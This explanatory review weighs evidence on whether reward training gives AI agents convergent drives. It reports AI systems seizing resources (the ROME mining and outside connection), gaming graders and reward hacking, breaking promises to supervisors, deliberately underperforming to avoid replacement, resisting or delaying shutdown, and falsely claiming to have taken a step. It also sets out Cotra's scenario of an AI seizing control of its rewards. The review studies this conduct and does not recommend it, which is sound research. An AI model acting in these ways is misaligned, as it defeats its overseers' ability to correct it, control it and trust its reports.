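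A similar test of the hiders would need more care. One could put a trained hider in an arena without seekers, reward it for reaching a marked spot, and see whether it still locked the ramps first. But the agents receive no information about anything out of their sight, so a hider among walls could not tell an empty arena from one with seekers around the corner, and locking the ramps might be a sensible precaution. The arena would have to be open enough for the hider to see that it was alone, and the ramps far enough from the marked spot that locking them reduced its reward. In the original game, the hiders could lock ramps during the preparation phase, when no agent received any reward, so training gave them little reason to learn when locking was unnecessary.

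## Language agents trained on rewards: power in text games and seized computing resources

The agents that collected keys and locked ramps began as networks with random weights, so they had no habits before training. An agent built on a language model starts with many habits, because the model has already learned to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. People wrote most of that text, and they write about ambition, greed and the fear of death. Some of their stories feature a machine that won't let anyone switch it off. A model that can continue such a story can also take the same kinds of actions once someone connects its output to tools.

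A tendency in a language agent may therefore predate its reward training. Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot and resists being switched off in 5 of 100 trials before any reward training. The laboratory then trains it on thousands of errands, repeats the test and again counts 5 in 100. Anyone who ran only the second test might attribute the resistance to the errands. If the count had risen to 20, the training would have strengthened the tendency, but the tendency might not have existed without the stories the model had learned from earlier.

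Inherited text also weakens the evidence from repeated runs. If ten networks with different random starting weights all learn the same behaviour, their environments probably favour it. But ten runs that start from one language model share its training text, which could also explain the behaviour. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text too.

### Power in text games

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to measure power-seeking in text. It consists of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes. In many scenes the player chooses from a list of actions, each labeled with the points it earns and any harms it involves, such as theft, deception or killing. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained by reinforcement learning were the best at reaching their goals in the original experiments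 and also behaved unethically most often.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated the comparison on ten of the games. The benchmark defines power as the ability to influence the state of the world, and measures four kinds: physical energy, money, influence over other characters' well-being, and social influence. The score is the sum of the amounts in every scene of a playthrough, scaled so that a player who chooses at random gets 100. If random play gathered 50 units on average and an agent gathered 80, the agent would score 160. This definition is much more concrete than the one in the theorems, where power depends on how many different goals an agent could still achieve.

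The researchers trained a separate agent on each game for 50,000 steps to earn as many points as possible. These agents used a pretrained language model to turn the text of each action into numbers, and learned to estimate how many points the action would lead to. The researchers also used Llama 2, a small language model from 2023, as an agent. They gave it a list of achievements to aim for but did not train it on the games.

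| Agent | Share of available points | Power | Harm to others' well-being | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 2, prompted to play | 12.8% | 101 | 98 | 104 |
| Llama 2, also prompted to behave ethically | 12.4% | 99 | 101 | 97 |
| Trained on points | 29.7% | 164 | 177 | 162 |
| Trained on points, with a penalty for harmful actions | 27.7% | 106 | 106 | 106 |

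The agents trained on points gained 64 per cent more power than random players, with increases of at least half in all four kinds of power. Llama 2 played about as badly as a random player and gained about as much power, so its result is weak evidence that language models don't seek power, and no evidence about today's much stronger models.

The trained agents may have gained so much power because it helped them earn points, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. But some games may award points for power directly. If a story gives the player an achievement for winning a championship, the fame that comes with the title is part of the goal. Longer playthroughs could also have contributed, because the power score adds up power over every scene. An agent that got further into the story would tend to accumulate more of everything, and harm and ethical violations did rise by similar amounts.

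The last row of the table suggests that the agents did not need most of this power to earn their points. The agents in that row were penalised during training for any action that a separate model judged immoral, harmful to others or power-seeking. They earned 93 per cent as many points as the agents without the penalty, but their excess power over random play was nine-tenths lower. Either the extra power had contributed little to the points, or there were other ways to earn them. This result also makes it unlikely that longer playthroughs explain the whole rise in power, unless the penalised agents earned their points in far fewer scenes.

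The behaviours that accompanied power-seeking also depended on how people had written the games. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered trained agents away from one kind of behaviour, they found that power-seeking tended to rise and fall with killing, physical harm and stealing, but to move in the opposite direction from deception and spying. They suggest that scenes often included deception as a milder alternative to violence. The pattern might be different in a collection of spy stories.

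The benchmark contains 134 games, but each agent in this comparison was trained and tested on just one, and the result is an average over ten such agents. None of them was tested in a game where power earned no reward. The result supports the claim that rewards in many of these games favour gaining power, but it doesn't show whether an agent trained across all of them would go on seeking power in a new one.

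### The ROME coding agent

In December 2025, a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba published *Let It Flow*, a technical report on ROME, a coding agent with real tools, and revised it the following month. ROME began as a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 language model. It writes and repairs software by running commands, reading the results and trying again.

The team assembled 76,000 task instances and records of agents attempting them. Each instance consists of a written request, a self-contained software environment and a set of automatic tests. ROME trained on more than a million trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's actions and the environment's responses. Many came from stronger models, and ROME learned from them by imitation. For reinforcement learning, the team kept roughly 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty from about 60,000 candidates, so rewards shaped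 ROME on far fewer tasks than the larger totals suggest. ROME earned a positive reward only if its work passed every test.

One morning, Alibaba's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal parts of the network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing many calculations. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals across several runs. When the researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They could see in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

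In one episode the agent opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside Alibaba's network. The team also found that graphics processors meant for training were mining cryptocurrency. No task included instructions to do either, and the researchers write that neither was needed to complete the tasks. They describe both as "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL [reinforcement learning] optimization".

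The report attracted little attention until March 2026, when the head of another AI company quoted the passage online. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) said the agent had "apparently decided" that more computing resources and money would help it complete its tasks. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* described the mining as a way to get a high score, and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) presented the incident alongside warnings about convergent instrumental goals. The team's own account gives no such motive. It comes closest with the word "instrumental", which the researchers do not define, and their phrase "side effects" suggests that the mining was not planned.

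### Why would a coding agent mine cryptocurrency?

If the agent sought resources to finish its tasks, mining was an odd choice, because it uses up computing power to produce money, and money could not make code pass its tests. The team had also removed tasks that relied on unstable outside services, so ROME had little to gain from the wider internet during reward training. The agent might still have reasoned badly, or drifted into a goal it had invented during a long task, as one reader suggested in the discussion of a LessWrong post, *the first confirmed instance of an llm going rogue*. The written reasoning from those episodes might settle this, but the team has not quoted any of it.

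Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* describes a much clearer case of resource-seeking, in which the stolen money had an obvious use. In that test, an OpenAI agent needed to pay a transaction fee to complete its task, and it took the money from someone else's account.

It is no easier to show that ROME learned a drive. Mining could have become a goal, as keys did in the maze game, only if gathering money or processors had first raised ROME's reward, and the team describes no tasks where it did. Reinforcement learning can accidentally strengthen a useless act that occurs in an episode that passes the tests. But the same act also occurs in episodes that fail, so over many episodes standard training should have little effect on how often the agent does it, unless the act slows the agent down.

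Imitation of text explains the choice of mining better. Before its reward training, ROME had learned from about a million code repositories and from tasks based on exchanges in developer forums. Live Science raises the possibility that this material included mining. Intruders who break into servers commonly use them to mine cryptocurrency, and security specialists write about such attacks at length. Much of the text about working at a server's command line describes either ordinary maintenance or a break-in. On this account, ROME mined because it had read about intruders doing so, not because it needed the money.

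The outside connection fits this account too. In *sfv's shortform*, a reader replying to sfv pointed out that such a connection would be almost useless to an agent already working inside Alibaba's cloud, but very useful to an attacker outside it. The reader suggested a different explanation, that the agent had installed a software package containing malicious code. The agent's logs would then show it starting the steps that led to the mining, as the team reports, even though it had only installed a tool. heise's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* states that the team ruled out manipulation through planted instructions. But in their account of the incident, the researchers write only that no prompt had requested the mining or the connection, and they don't discuss malicious packages.

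Chance is another possible explanation. Reinforcement learning relies on trial and error, and an agent with a command line can try almost anything. If it started mining in one episode out of 100,000, a million episodes would contain about ten cases, enough to set off alarms at irregular intervals. Such exploration explains why strange acts happen at all. But a random string of commands would hardly ever produce a working miner, so explaining why the acts took this form also requires considering what the model learned from its pretraining text.

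Readers in the LessWrong discussion quoted a later post on X, attributed to Alibaba, that gives another account. According to the post, a model was asked to investigate unusual processor use on a server, and it simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process to investigate. The post also says that everything stayed inside an isolated sandbox and affected nothing outside it. If this is right, the mining was a misguided way to do the task rather than an attempt to gain money or computing power.

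The statement is hard to reconcile with the technical report, which describes repeated violations, a connection to an outside computer and behaviour beyond the intended sandbox, though it may refer to only one of the episodes. It was also reported second-hand, and neither the team nor Alibaba had responded to questions when Axios published *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* in March. No one appears to have independently replicated the reported behaviour.

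It isn't certain that the agent was ROME. The team describes the incident in a section on preparing training data and says it happened while they were generating trajectories. One reader inferred that the agent might have been one of the stronger models whose work ROME was to imitate. But the team also refers to reinforcement learning records and says the behaviour arose during that kind of training. If a stronger model was responsible, the incident would provide no evidence about the effects of ROME's rewards.

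### The missing comparison

Researchers could test these explanations by counting how often an agent seizes resources at each stage of training, since each explanation predicts a different result. The agent would need the same tasks, tools and network access in every test, and its weights would have to stay fixed during the test.

| Explanation | Before reward training | After reward training | In tasks where the resources cannot help |
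|---|---|---|---|
| Resources as a means to finish the task | Rare, if the agent does not yet see their use | More common | Close to zero |
| A learned drive for resources | Rare | More common | Still common |
| Imitation of text | Already present | Not necessarily more common | Depends on how closely the task resembles such text |
| Exploration by chance | Present at a low rate | Falls as the agent settles on what works | About the same |
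| Malicious software | Depends on which packages the agent installs | Depends on which packages the agent installs | Depends on which packages the agent installs |

The ROME team's account of the incident gives no rates for any of these columns. The researchers write that they analysed their logs statistically, but they use the results to sort the problems into three broad categories: safety and security, staying within human instructions, and trustworthiness. They then built training tasks with hidden temptations, such as a chance to alter protected system files, and gave ROME examples of safe behaviour to learn from. This may well have made the agent safer, but it doesn't show what caused the behaviour.

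Detecting rare behaviour also takes many episodes. If an agent seizes resources once in 100,000 episodes, an experimenter needs about 300,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A few hundred test runs without a seizure before reward training would therefore not show that the tendency was absent.

### Written answers before and after reward training

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) makes a before-and-after comparison on a different model, using written answers instead of actions. It uses OLMo-3, an openly available family of language models whose makers released copies saved throughout training. The 7-billion-parameter version learned first from worked examples, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and then through reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards (RLVR) on tasks such as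 mathematics and coding.

The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 written scenarios, which covered evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, deception, hiding unwanted behaviour and strategically appearing obedient. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental convergence, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as positive. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the answers again as a check.

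| Stage of training | Positive answers | Agreement between the two judges |
|---|---|---|
| After worked examples | 25.0% | 75% |
| After preference pairs | 38.2% | 64% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 55% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% | 70% |
| Step 1,050 | 18.4% | 80% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 88% |

A quarter of the answers were already positive before any reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that a tendency to write such answers can come from earlier training. This doesn't show that human stories were the source, because the worked examples may also have contributed. The scenarios also encourage such answers. In one, the model helps to organise a climate conference that sceptics plan to attend, and the prompt includes a question about steps that "humans may not immediately notice".

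The comparison provides little evidence that reinforcement learning steadily strengthens these tendencies. Most of the early rise came from the preference pairs, before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is a single high reading, with neighbouring readings between 34 and 38 per cent, and the judges agreed least about it. The later fall is more convincing. Of the 19 scenarios with positive answers after the worked examples, only 6 still had them in the final model, while 3 others had gained them. In the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent between the same two stages.

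Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the fall may have happened because reinforcement learning of this kind mostly makes a model more likely to give some of the answers it could already produce, and less likely to give the others. The power-seeking answers would then have become rarer without the model losing the ability to give them. Another possible reason is that the researchers cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Reinforcement learning often makes a model reason at greater length, and if that happened here, more of the later answers may have ended before they reached a plan.

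Writing about a plan also differs from carrying it out, so these percentages are not a substitute for the rates at which agents with tools resist shutdown, or for the missing figures on ROME. A model is rewarded for a correct proof or a working program whether or not it has money or expects to be running tomorrow. Reward training could have a different effect in tasks where an agent has to earn, save or protect something to succeed.

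## Seeking a high score, when every training environment has a grader

Every task in reward training, whatever its subject, tools or length, has a *grader*, the test, program or model that decides how much reward an attempt receives. If training favours whatever is useful in every environment, as Singh and colleagues proposed for evolved rewards, then attention to the score is a stronger candidate for a convergent drive than the pursuit of any resource, since money and extra processors each help with only some tasks. This drive would be convergent across environments but not across final goals. If an agent wants parcels delivered, a high score helps it only while its work is being graded, whereas it can always use electricity.

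### Playing the training game

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) follows this idea through an imaginary company, Magma, which trains a model called Alex by reinforcement learning on mathematics puzzles, software, games, business advice and much else. The rewards come from human judgement, or from measures that people have decided to trust, such as a game score. This varied training gives Alex a broad understanding of the world, including its own situation. Cotra compares Alex to an English student who knows how the professor's politics affect the marks.

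Evaluators sometimes get a fact wrong when Alex knows better, and then the honest answer earns less reward than the one they expect. Alex therefore earns more by working out what evaluators will approve of than by always being honest. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". More careful evaluators, more varied tasks and penalties for lies that people catch would all change how Alex plays, but honesty would earn as much only if no training task rewarded deceit. The argument assumes that Magma builds the most powerful model it can, that this training method works, and that the company takes only the obvious precautions.

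A small example shows why variety does not help here as it did with the coin. Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 coding tasks worth one point each. In 20 of them, the grader is faulty and rejects correct programs. There are ten kinds of fault, each affecting two tasks.

| Policy | Points with 20 faulty graders | Points if every grader is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the user intended | 980 | 1,000 |
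| The same, plus one trick that exploits one kind of fault | 982 | 1,000 |
| Work out what each grader checks, and satisfy it | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The 2 per cent of tasks here that separate the score from the user's intention reward the agent for following the score, whereas the 2 per cent of CoinRun levels with a moved coin penalised following the proxy. For this reason, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, doubt that a wider range of training tasks would remove the habit of following the score. Sound graders could reverse the incentive if working out what they check takes effort. If that effort reduced the score by a thousandth of a point per task, the last policy would score 999 and lose to the first, which would score 1,000.

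### Does a trained agent aim at its reward?

Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking assume agents that maximise reward, argues that trained agents generally will not aim for reward. On this view, reward is a number that the learning algorithm uses to adjust the network, making the decisions that led to the reward more likely. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that lead it to recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. Suppose the robot later discovers that pressing a button produces the reward. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and leave the rubbish on the floor, so a robot that cares about clearing rubbish has a reason not to press it.

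Turner also argues that even if training selects for reward, it doesn't follow that the agent seeks reward. Evolution selected animals for how well they reproduced, but most animals pursue food and mates without any concept of reproductive success. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it.

The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply from the essayist Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. AIXI, for example, maximises expected reward by definition. Turner conceded that if a network is trained on very varied tasks, training might strengthen thoughts about reward more than thoughts about any one task, because tasks like solving a maze and writing a sonnet have little in common besides reward. Turner also conceded that a language model has read about reward before it receives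 any, so training could reinforce thoughts about reward from the start.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Turner's claim is about the reward signal itself, and the test is whether an agent would choose to get the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward. Cotra's early steps need only an agent that aims to satisfy its evaluators. A coding agent that writes a program to fit a faulty test may never think about the reward, so this kind of cheating is weak evidence against Turner's claim.

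### From one trick to a general habit

Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that sorts parcels by delivery date, and the test checks three lists. The agent can't get its program to work, so it reads the test file and writes code that returns the three expected answers. The test passes, and training makes every decision in that attempt slightly more likely, including the decision to read the test file.

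The next task has different answers, so the stored lists are useless, but reading the test file helps again. In another task the tests are hidden, and the agent does better if it guesses what they contain. Later the grader is a language model that reads only the agent's summary, so the agent gains by guessing what that model will score highly. Each trick earns reward in only one kind of task, but trying to work out what the grader checks earns reward in all of them, so training strengthens that habit every time.

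Any of these steps can fail. The agent may never try the shortcut, the designers may repair the test, or the network may learn a separate trick for each kind of task. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always tells the testing software to skip the difficult tests. It could do this by rote, without a general drive to score well with graders.

The habit can also begin honestly, as when a careful programmer asks whether the tests will include an empty list and then handles empty lists properly. Evidence from OpenAI suggests this route matters.

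### More reasoning about graders during o3's training

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved during capabilities training, before any safety training. An automated monitor read the model's written reasoning and flagged examples of *metagaming*, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story a task presents. In a tabletop game, a player metagames by using knowledge that their character could not have.

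Metagaming became more common as training went on, both in tests of alignment and in hard engineering tasks. The model remarked that it seemed to be in an alignment test in 20.6 per cent of samples from such tests, up from 2 per cent earlier, although it had not trained on environments of that kind. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise in metagaming, because in one test metagaming increased steadily while the amount of reasoning hardly changed. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often.

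The habit depended on incentives. In one test, the researchers told the model that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, and remarks about being evaluated became much more common over training. When they said a score below the threshold would block deployment, there was no such increase.

Successful *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading, was very rare throughout this stretch of training, so it is unlikely to explain most of the increase. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe metagaming as "convergently useful reasoning", and a model that solves its tasks honestly can use it too.

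Later alignment training had very different effects from one test to another:

| Test | Metagaming, late in capabilities training | Metagaming, released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions on which a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |

The researchers could not yet tell whether the steep fall in the last row means that the model stopped thinking about graders there or that it stopped writing such thoughts down. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* raises the same doubt, because the released o3 scored lower on the paper's small test than two earlier versions did. Reasoning about graders is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of its own staff's coding conversations and 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

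Written reasoning is also hard to interpret. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* re-examines the published transcripts and questions whether they show metagaming at all. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves found that the model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and they often could not tell whether it thought it was in training or in a test.

### Training on graders that a model can cheat

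MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that when models learned to cheat in the company's production training environments, known as reward hacking, this led to misaligned behaviour in other situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed this up outside a company's production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. According to Højmark and colleagues, wording the training instructions to allow the cheat is a partly effective remedy. If the same rewarded cheat leads to less misalignment elsewhere when the instructions allow it, what a model learns depends on how it understands the cheat as well as on the reward.

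Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, took the same process much further. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 production environments with varied tasks, each known to have a grader that the model could fool. They regard this as a plausible stand-in for an ordinary training run whose designers made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

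The model learned to cheat during training, and in later simulations it broke security rules and interfered with oversight when doing so could raise its score. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score well. In tests with no clear grader, or where misbehaving could not raise the score, it appeared aligned.

Unlike the account of ROME, this study compares the model before and after the training. The starting model never carried out unauthorised attacks in the same simulations, so something in the training produced them. To show that the cause was the faulty graders, and not so much reinforcement learning in general, researchers would need to train a second copy of the starting model for as long on sound graders.

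A model can also carry cheating to a new task without any training in between. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents a problem with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and told them not to cheat. Some agents saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. All the agents then received a second problem, with no teammates' work shown. When the agents continued in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen the cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, where no work carried an "accepted" label, many agents cheated on the first problem but none of 3,055 did on the second.

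The models' weights didn't change, so the habit depended on the conversation and mostly disappeared without it. These results don't show what training would do, but they complicate testing for its effects, because a model that cheats on two tasks in a row may be following its own earlier example rather than a habit learned in training.

### Wanting the score, or making sense of an unclear task

NIST, the American standards institute, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent. This definition makes sense for judging whether a test measures what it should, but a count of such cases doesn't show why the model cheated. For example, if a task description asks for parcels to be sorted by date and the test checks that they are sorted by weight, either could be the mistake, and a model that follows the test may be honestly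 trying to give the user what they want.

Researchers can remove this excuse by making the user's request clear and having the grader reward something else. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a late copy of o3 was asked for an odd number. A stray block of data beside the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But a single selected transcript is weak evidence, and capable models often recognise such a set-up as a test. One model gave the right answer, but its reasoning was that graders would reward siding with the user.

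The study therefore changed what the models believed before the test. The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and news articles, according to which OpenAI's grader rewards one way of writing code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. For a coding feature f, the measure is

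gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

where R is the share of programs that contain f. A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, one that follows users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero. Teaching a model only what the grader prefers would not be enough, because the model might infer that users want the same thing.

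The researchers applied this to four copies of o3 from different points in its capabilities training, using three features of coding style and 14 tests. They added the company's leadership and an invented European law as rival authorities. On average, later copies sided more strongly with the grader against each of the others. The gaps changed comparatively little when the grader was not involved, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority. The gap also grew in gpt-oss-120b, an open model, after another group trained it to cheat on coding tests. For a choice between two ways of building a list, the gap averaged 33 percentage points before that training and 86 after. In a second cheating model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

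Quotation marks and loops are matters of taste, so the researchers added a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
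| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy was more dishonest than the early one under one belief about what the grader rewarded, and more honest under the other. Training between the two copies seems to have made the model's honesty depend on that belief, rather than making it dishonest in general. A second test of honesty gave a similar result.

This is good evidence that the later copies were not merely guessing what users wanted, but it comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have had side effects. It also does not establish a learned drive. The weights stayed fixed during the tests, so no score could have affected the model, but the model, like the robot whose everlasting battery has a gauge that reads "low", had no way to know this.

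To test for a drive, an experimenter could give a model good reason to believe that a program will display a score and then delete it, with no effect on training or on anyone's decisions. The user's wish would have to be clear, and a higher score would have to make the result worse for the user. A model that still pursued the score would show a learned drive. None of these experiments included such a test. Anthropic's cheating model behaved well when there was no clear grader, which suggests that it stops cheating when it sees no score to win. This doesn't show whether it would pursue a score that has no effect.

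### Would a score-seeker want resources and survival?

Cotra expects that Alex would eventually try to take permanent control of its rewards. Once many copies of Alex are doing research faster than people can follow, this would be a surer way to a high reward than pleasing the evaluators. Alex would then have to stop people from taking that control back. If Magma caught an early attempt and penalised it, Alex might mainly learn to wait for a better chance.

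Whether an agent that seeks a high score also seeks resources and survival depends largely on how far ahead it looks and whether its score has a ceiling. If a coding task is worth 1 point for a passing program and nothing otherwise, an agent with a 95 per cent chance of passing can raise its expected score by at most 0.05 points through extra computing power, stolen answers or anything else, so even a small drawback should deter it. On a task that it cannot do honestly, the same resources could raise its score by a whole point. If the score is a company's profit, there may always be more to gain. A score-seeking agent has reason to avoid being switched off until the grader has finished, but no reason afterwards if it cares only about this one score.

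Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly argues that such agents are safer in many ways than a schemer whose aims require control of the world. Each copy cares only about the reward for its own current actions, so the copies share no goal, and many would be content with something easy to provide. The essay still expects an enormous risk of losing control if such agents become far more capable than people. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that training could equally well produce related motives with different risks. For example, an agent that wanted its behaviour to survive the next round of training would care about more than its current score.

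The experimental evidence is mixed. Qi and colleagues found no sign that their model tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current episode, even though it went to great lengths for a score. But *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* (2025) reports that some models trained on written examples of low-stakes cheating tried to avoid deletion. Imitation may explain the difference. A model that learns to write like an AI that cheats may also take on other traits of the rogue AIs it has read about, whether or not those traits would help its score.

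The connection could also run in the other direction. A model that already wants to avoid modification has a reason to please its grader, because low scores lead to changes in its weights. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* judges that current models probably please the grader with no further motive, but places the two cases on a spectrum. Both kinds of model would earn the same score in training, and Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish them. They should behave differently when pleasing the grader would expose them to modification, which only the model that wants the score for its own sake would accept.

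## Tests of self-preservation in current language-model agents

Researchers can also test directly whether a model accepts its own shutdown or replacement. Self-preservation is a strong candidate for a convergent goal, because theorems show that avoiding shutdown is the best policy for most goals in many idealised environments. Since 2025, several groups have tested fully trained language models for it. Every group found some self-preservation, but the rates range from under 1 per cent to over 75 per cent, partly because the groups count different things.

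### Agents that decide their own future

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SURVAIVAL*, gave agents tools and had a simulated human let them make decisions about themselves. In one scenario, a research assistant has to stop for a security update. Its tools reveal that stopping means permanent deletion and that nobody would probably notice if it kept running. The human then leaves the decision to the agent. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model, replied that it would keep running in the background and never called the shutdown tool.

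In this study, self-preservation means any behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses an agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason for the behaviour. The definition excludes an agent that first checks the facts or tries a legitimate smaller fix. The 46 basic scenarios cover nine kinds of decision, such as handing work to a replacement or reporting one's own fault, and 96 variants change one condition at a time. A language model judged each conversation, and a rule-based check of the tool-call log showed whether the step the human needed had happened.

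The 15 models showed self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes, and in 70 per cent of those cases the step never happened. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 64 per cent. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, had one of the lowest rates.

Models with similar self-preservation rates can behave very differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 55 per cent of its cases and interfered directly with the shutdown or replacement in 46 per cent. Claude Haiku 5.5 hardly ever did either. It mostly delayed, and in 43 per cent of its cases it handed the decision back to the human. Zhang and colleagues count this as self-preservation because the human had already delegated the decision, but they accept that deferring can be reasonable. The two models' rates would differ much more under a narrower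 definition.

Someone reading only the conversations would have missed much of this. In 35 per cent of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step and never did, and in another 9 per cent it falsely claimed to have taken it. This is a good reason to give less weight to tests that only collect written answers.

### Protecting itself or protecting the task

Twelve of the scenarios start with every condition set to encourage self-preservation. For example, the agent faces permanent deletion, and its work will probably fail if it is deleted. Zhang and colleagues then relaxed one condition at a time. The table gives the starting rates as shares of all episodes, followed by the changes in percentage points.

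| Change to the scenario | Self-preservation that blocked the outcome | Self-preservation in which the agent cited its own fate | Self-preservation in which the agent cited its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting rate) | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| The agent faces restriction instead of deletion | −12 | −7 | 0 |
| Somebody else can cover the work | −8 | 0 | −6 |
| The human asks for each check in turn | −7 | 0 | −6 |
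| The human gives priority to the people at risk | −7 | +1 | −6 |

The total therefore seems to combine at least two tendencies. Agents that talk about their own fate respond to how much they stand to lose, while agents that talk about their task respond to whether they are needed for it. However, an agent's stated reason is imperfect evidence. In 35 of its 79 self-preservation cases, gpt-oss-120b reasoned privately mainly about its own survival, but it told the human so in only 17 of those 35.

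Pairs of scenarios that differ only in what happens to the agent are more informative. In one pair, agents took a short knowledge test and deliberately answered wrongly in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5 per cent when the score had no consequences. Commitment to completing a task can't easily explain this, because the agents were failing the task they were given. Imitation could explain it, since the model's training data includes stories about machines that hide their abilities to stay alive.

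Other pairs suggest that agents are often protecting something other than themselves. A coding agent resisted deleting its memory in 10 per cent of episodes, but in 54 per cent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. When a cost cut threatened one service, agents protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves (64 against 51 per cent, a difference that may be due to chance).

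The models showed self-preservation in 69 per cent of episodes that asked them to give up access or computing power, a far higher rate than in scenarios about accepting shutdown. All 15 models did so at least sometimes, and 13 had their highest rate, or tied for it, on this kind of decision. This fits Bostrom's list of convergent goals, which includes acquiring resources, but the study averages only about five basic scenarios per kind of decision.

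In 95 per cent of Kimi K3's episodes with saved reasoning and 98 per cent of Qwen3.8-27B's, the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably a test. The judge still found self-preservation in 29 and 48 per cent, respectively. Recognising a test therefore doesn't prevent the behaviour, but because the models suspected a test, these results don't show whether they would do the same in real work.

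### The same upgrade, judged from both sides

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, test whether a model's advice changes with the role it is given. Suppose a company's current AI system scores 77 per cent on a set of questions and a possible replacement scores 81. The researchers tell a model that it is the current system and ask whether the company should keep it. They then tell the same model that it is the replacement and ask again, with the same scores. Switching has costs, so a sensible adviser could prefer either system, but it should prefer the same one both times.

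The measure is

self-preservation rate = scenarios in which the model favours whichever system it plays ÷ all scenarios

Across 1,000 generated scenarios, in which the new system was better by up to five percentage points on average, 13 of the 23 models had inconsistency rates above 40 per cent. Random choices would give a rate of 25 per cent. The highest rate was 77.7 per cent, for a version of Grok 4 without extended reasoning, and the lowest was 3.5 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most models were more inconsistent when the two systems performed similarly. They raised costs and risks that nobody had mentioned when they were in the role of the current system, but dismissed them when they were in the role of the replacement.

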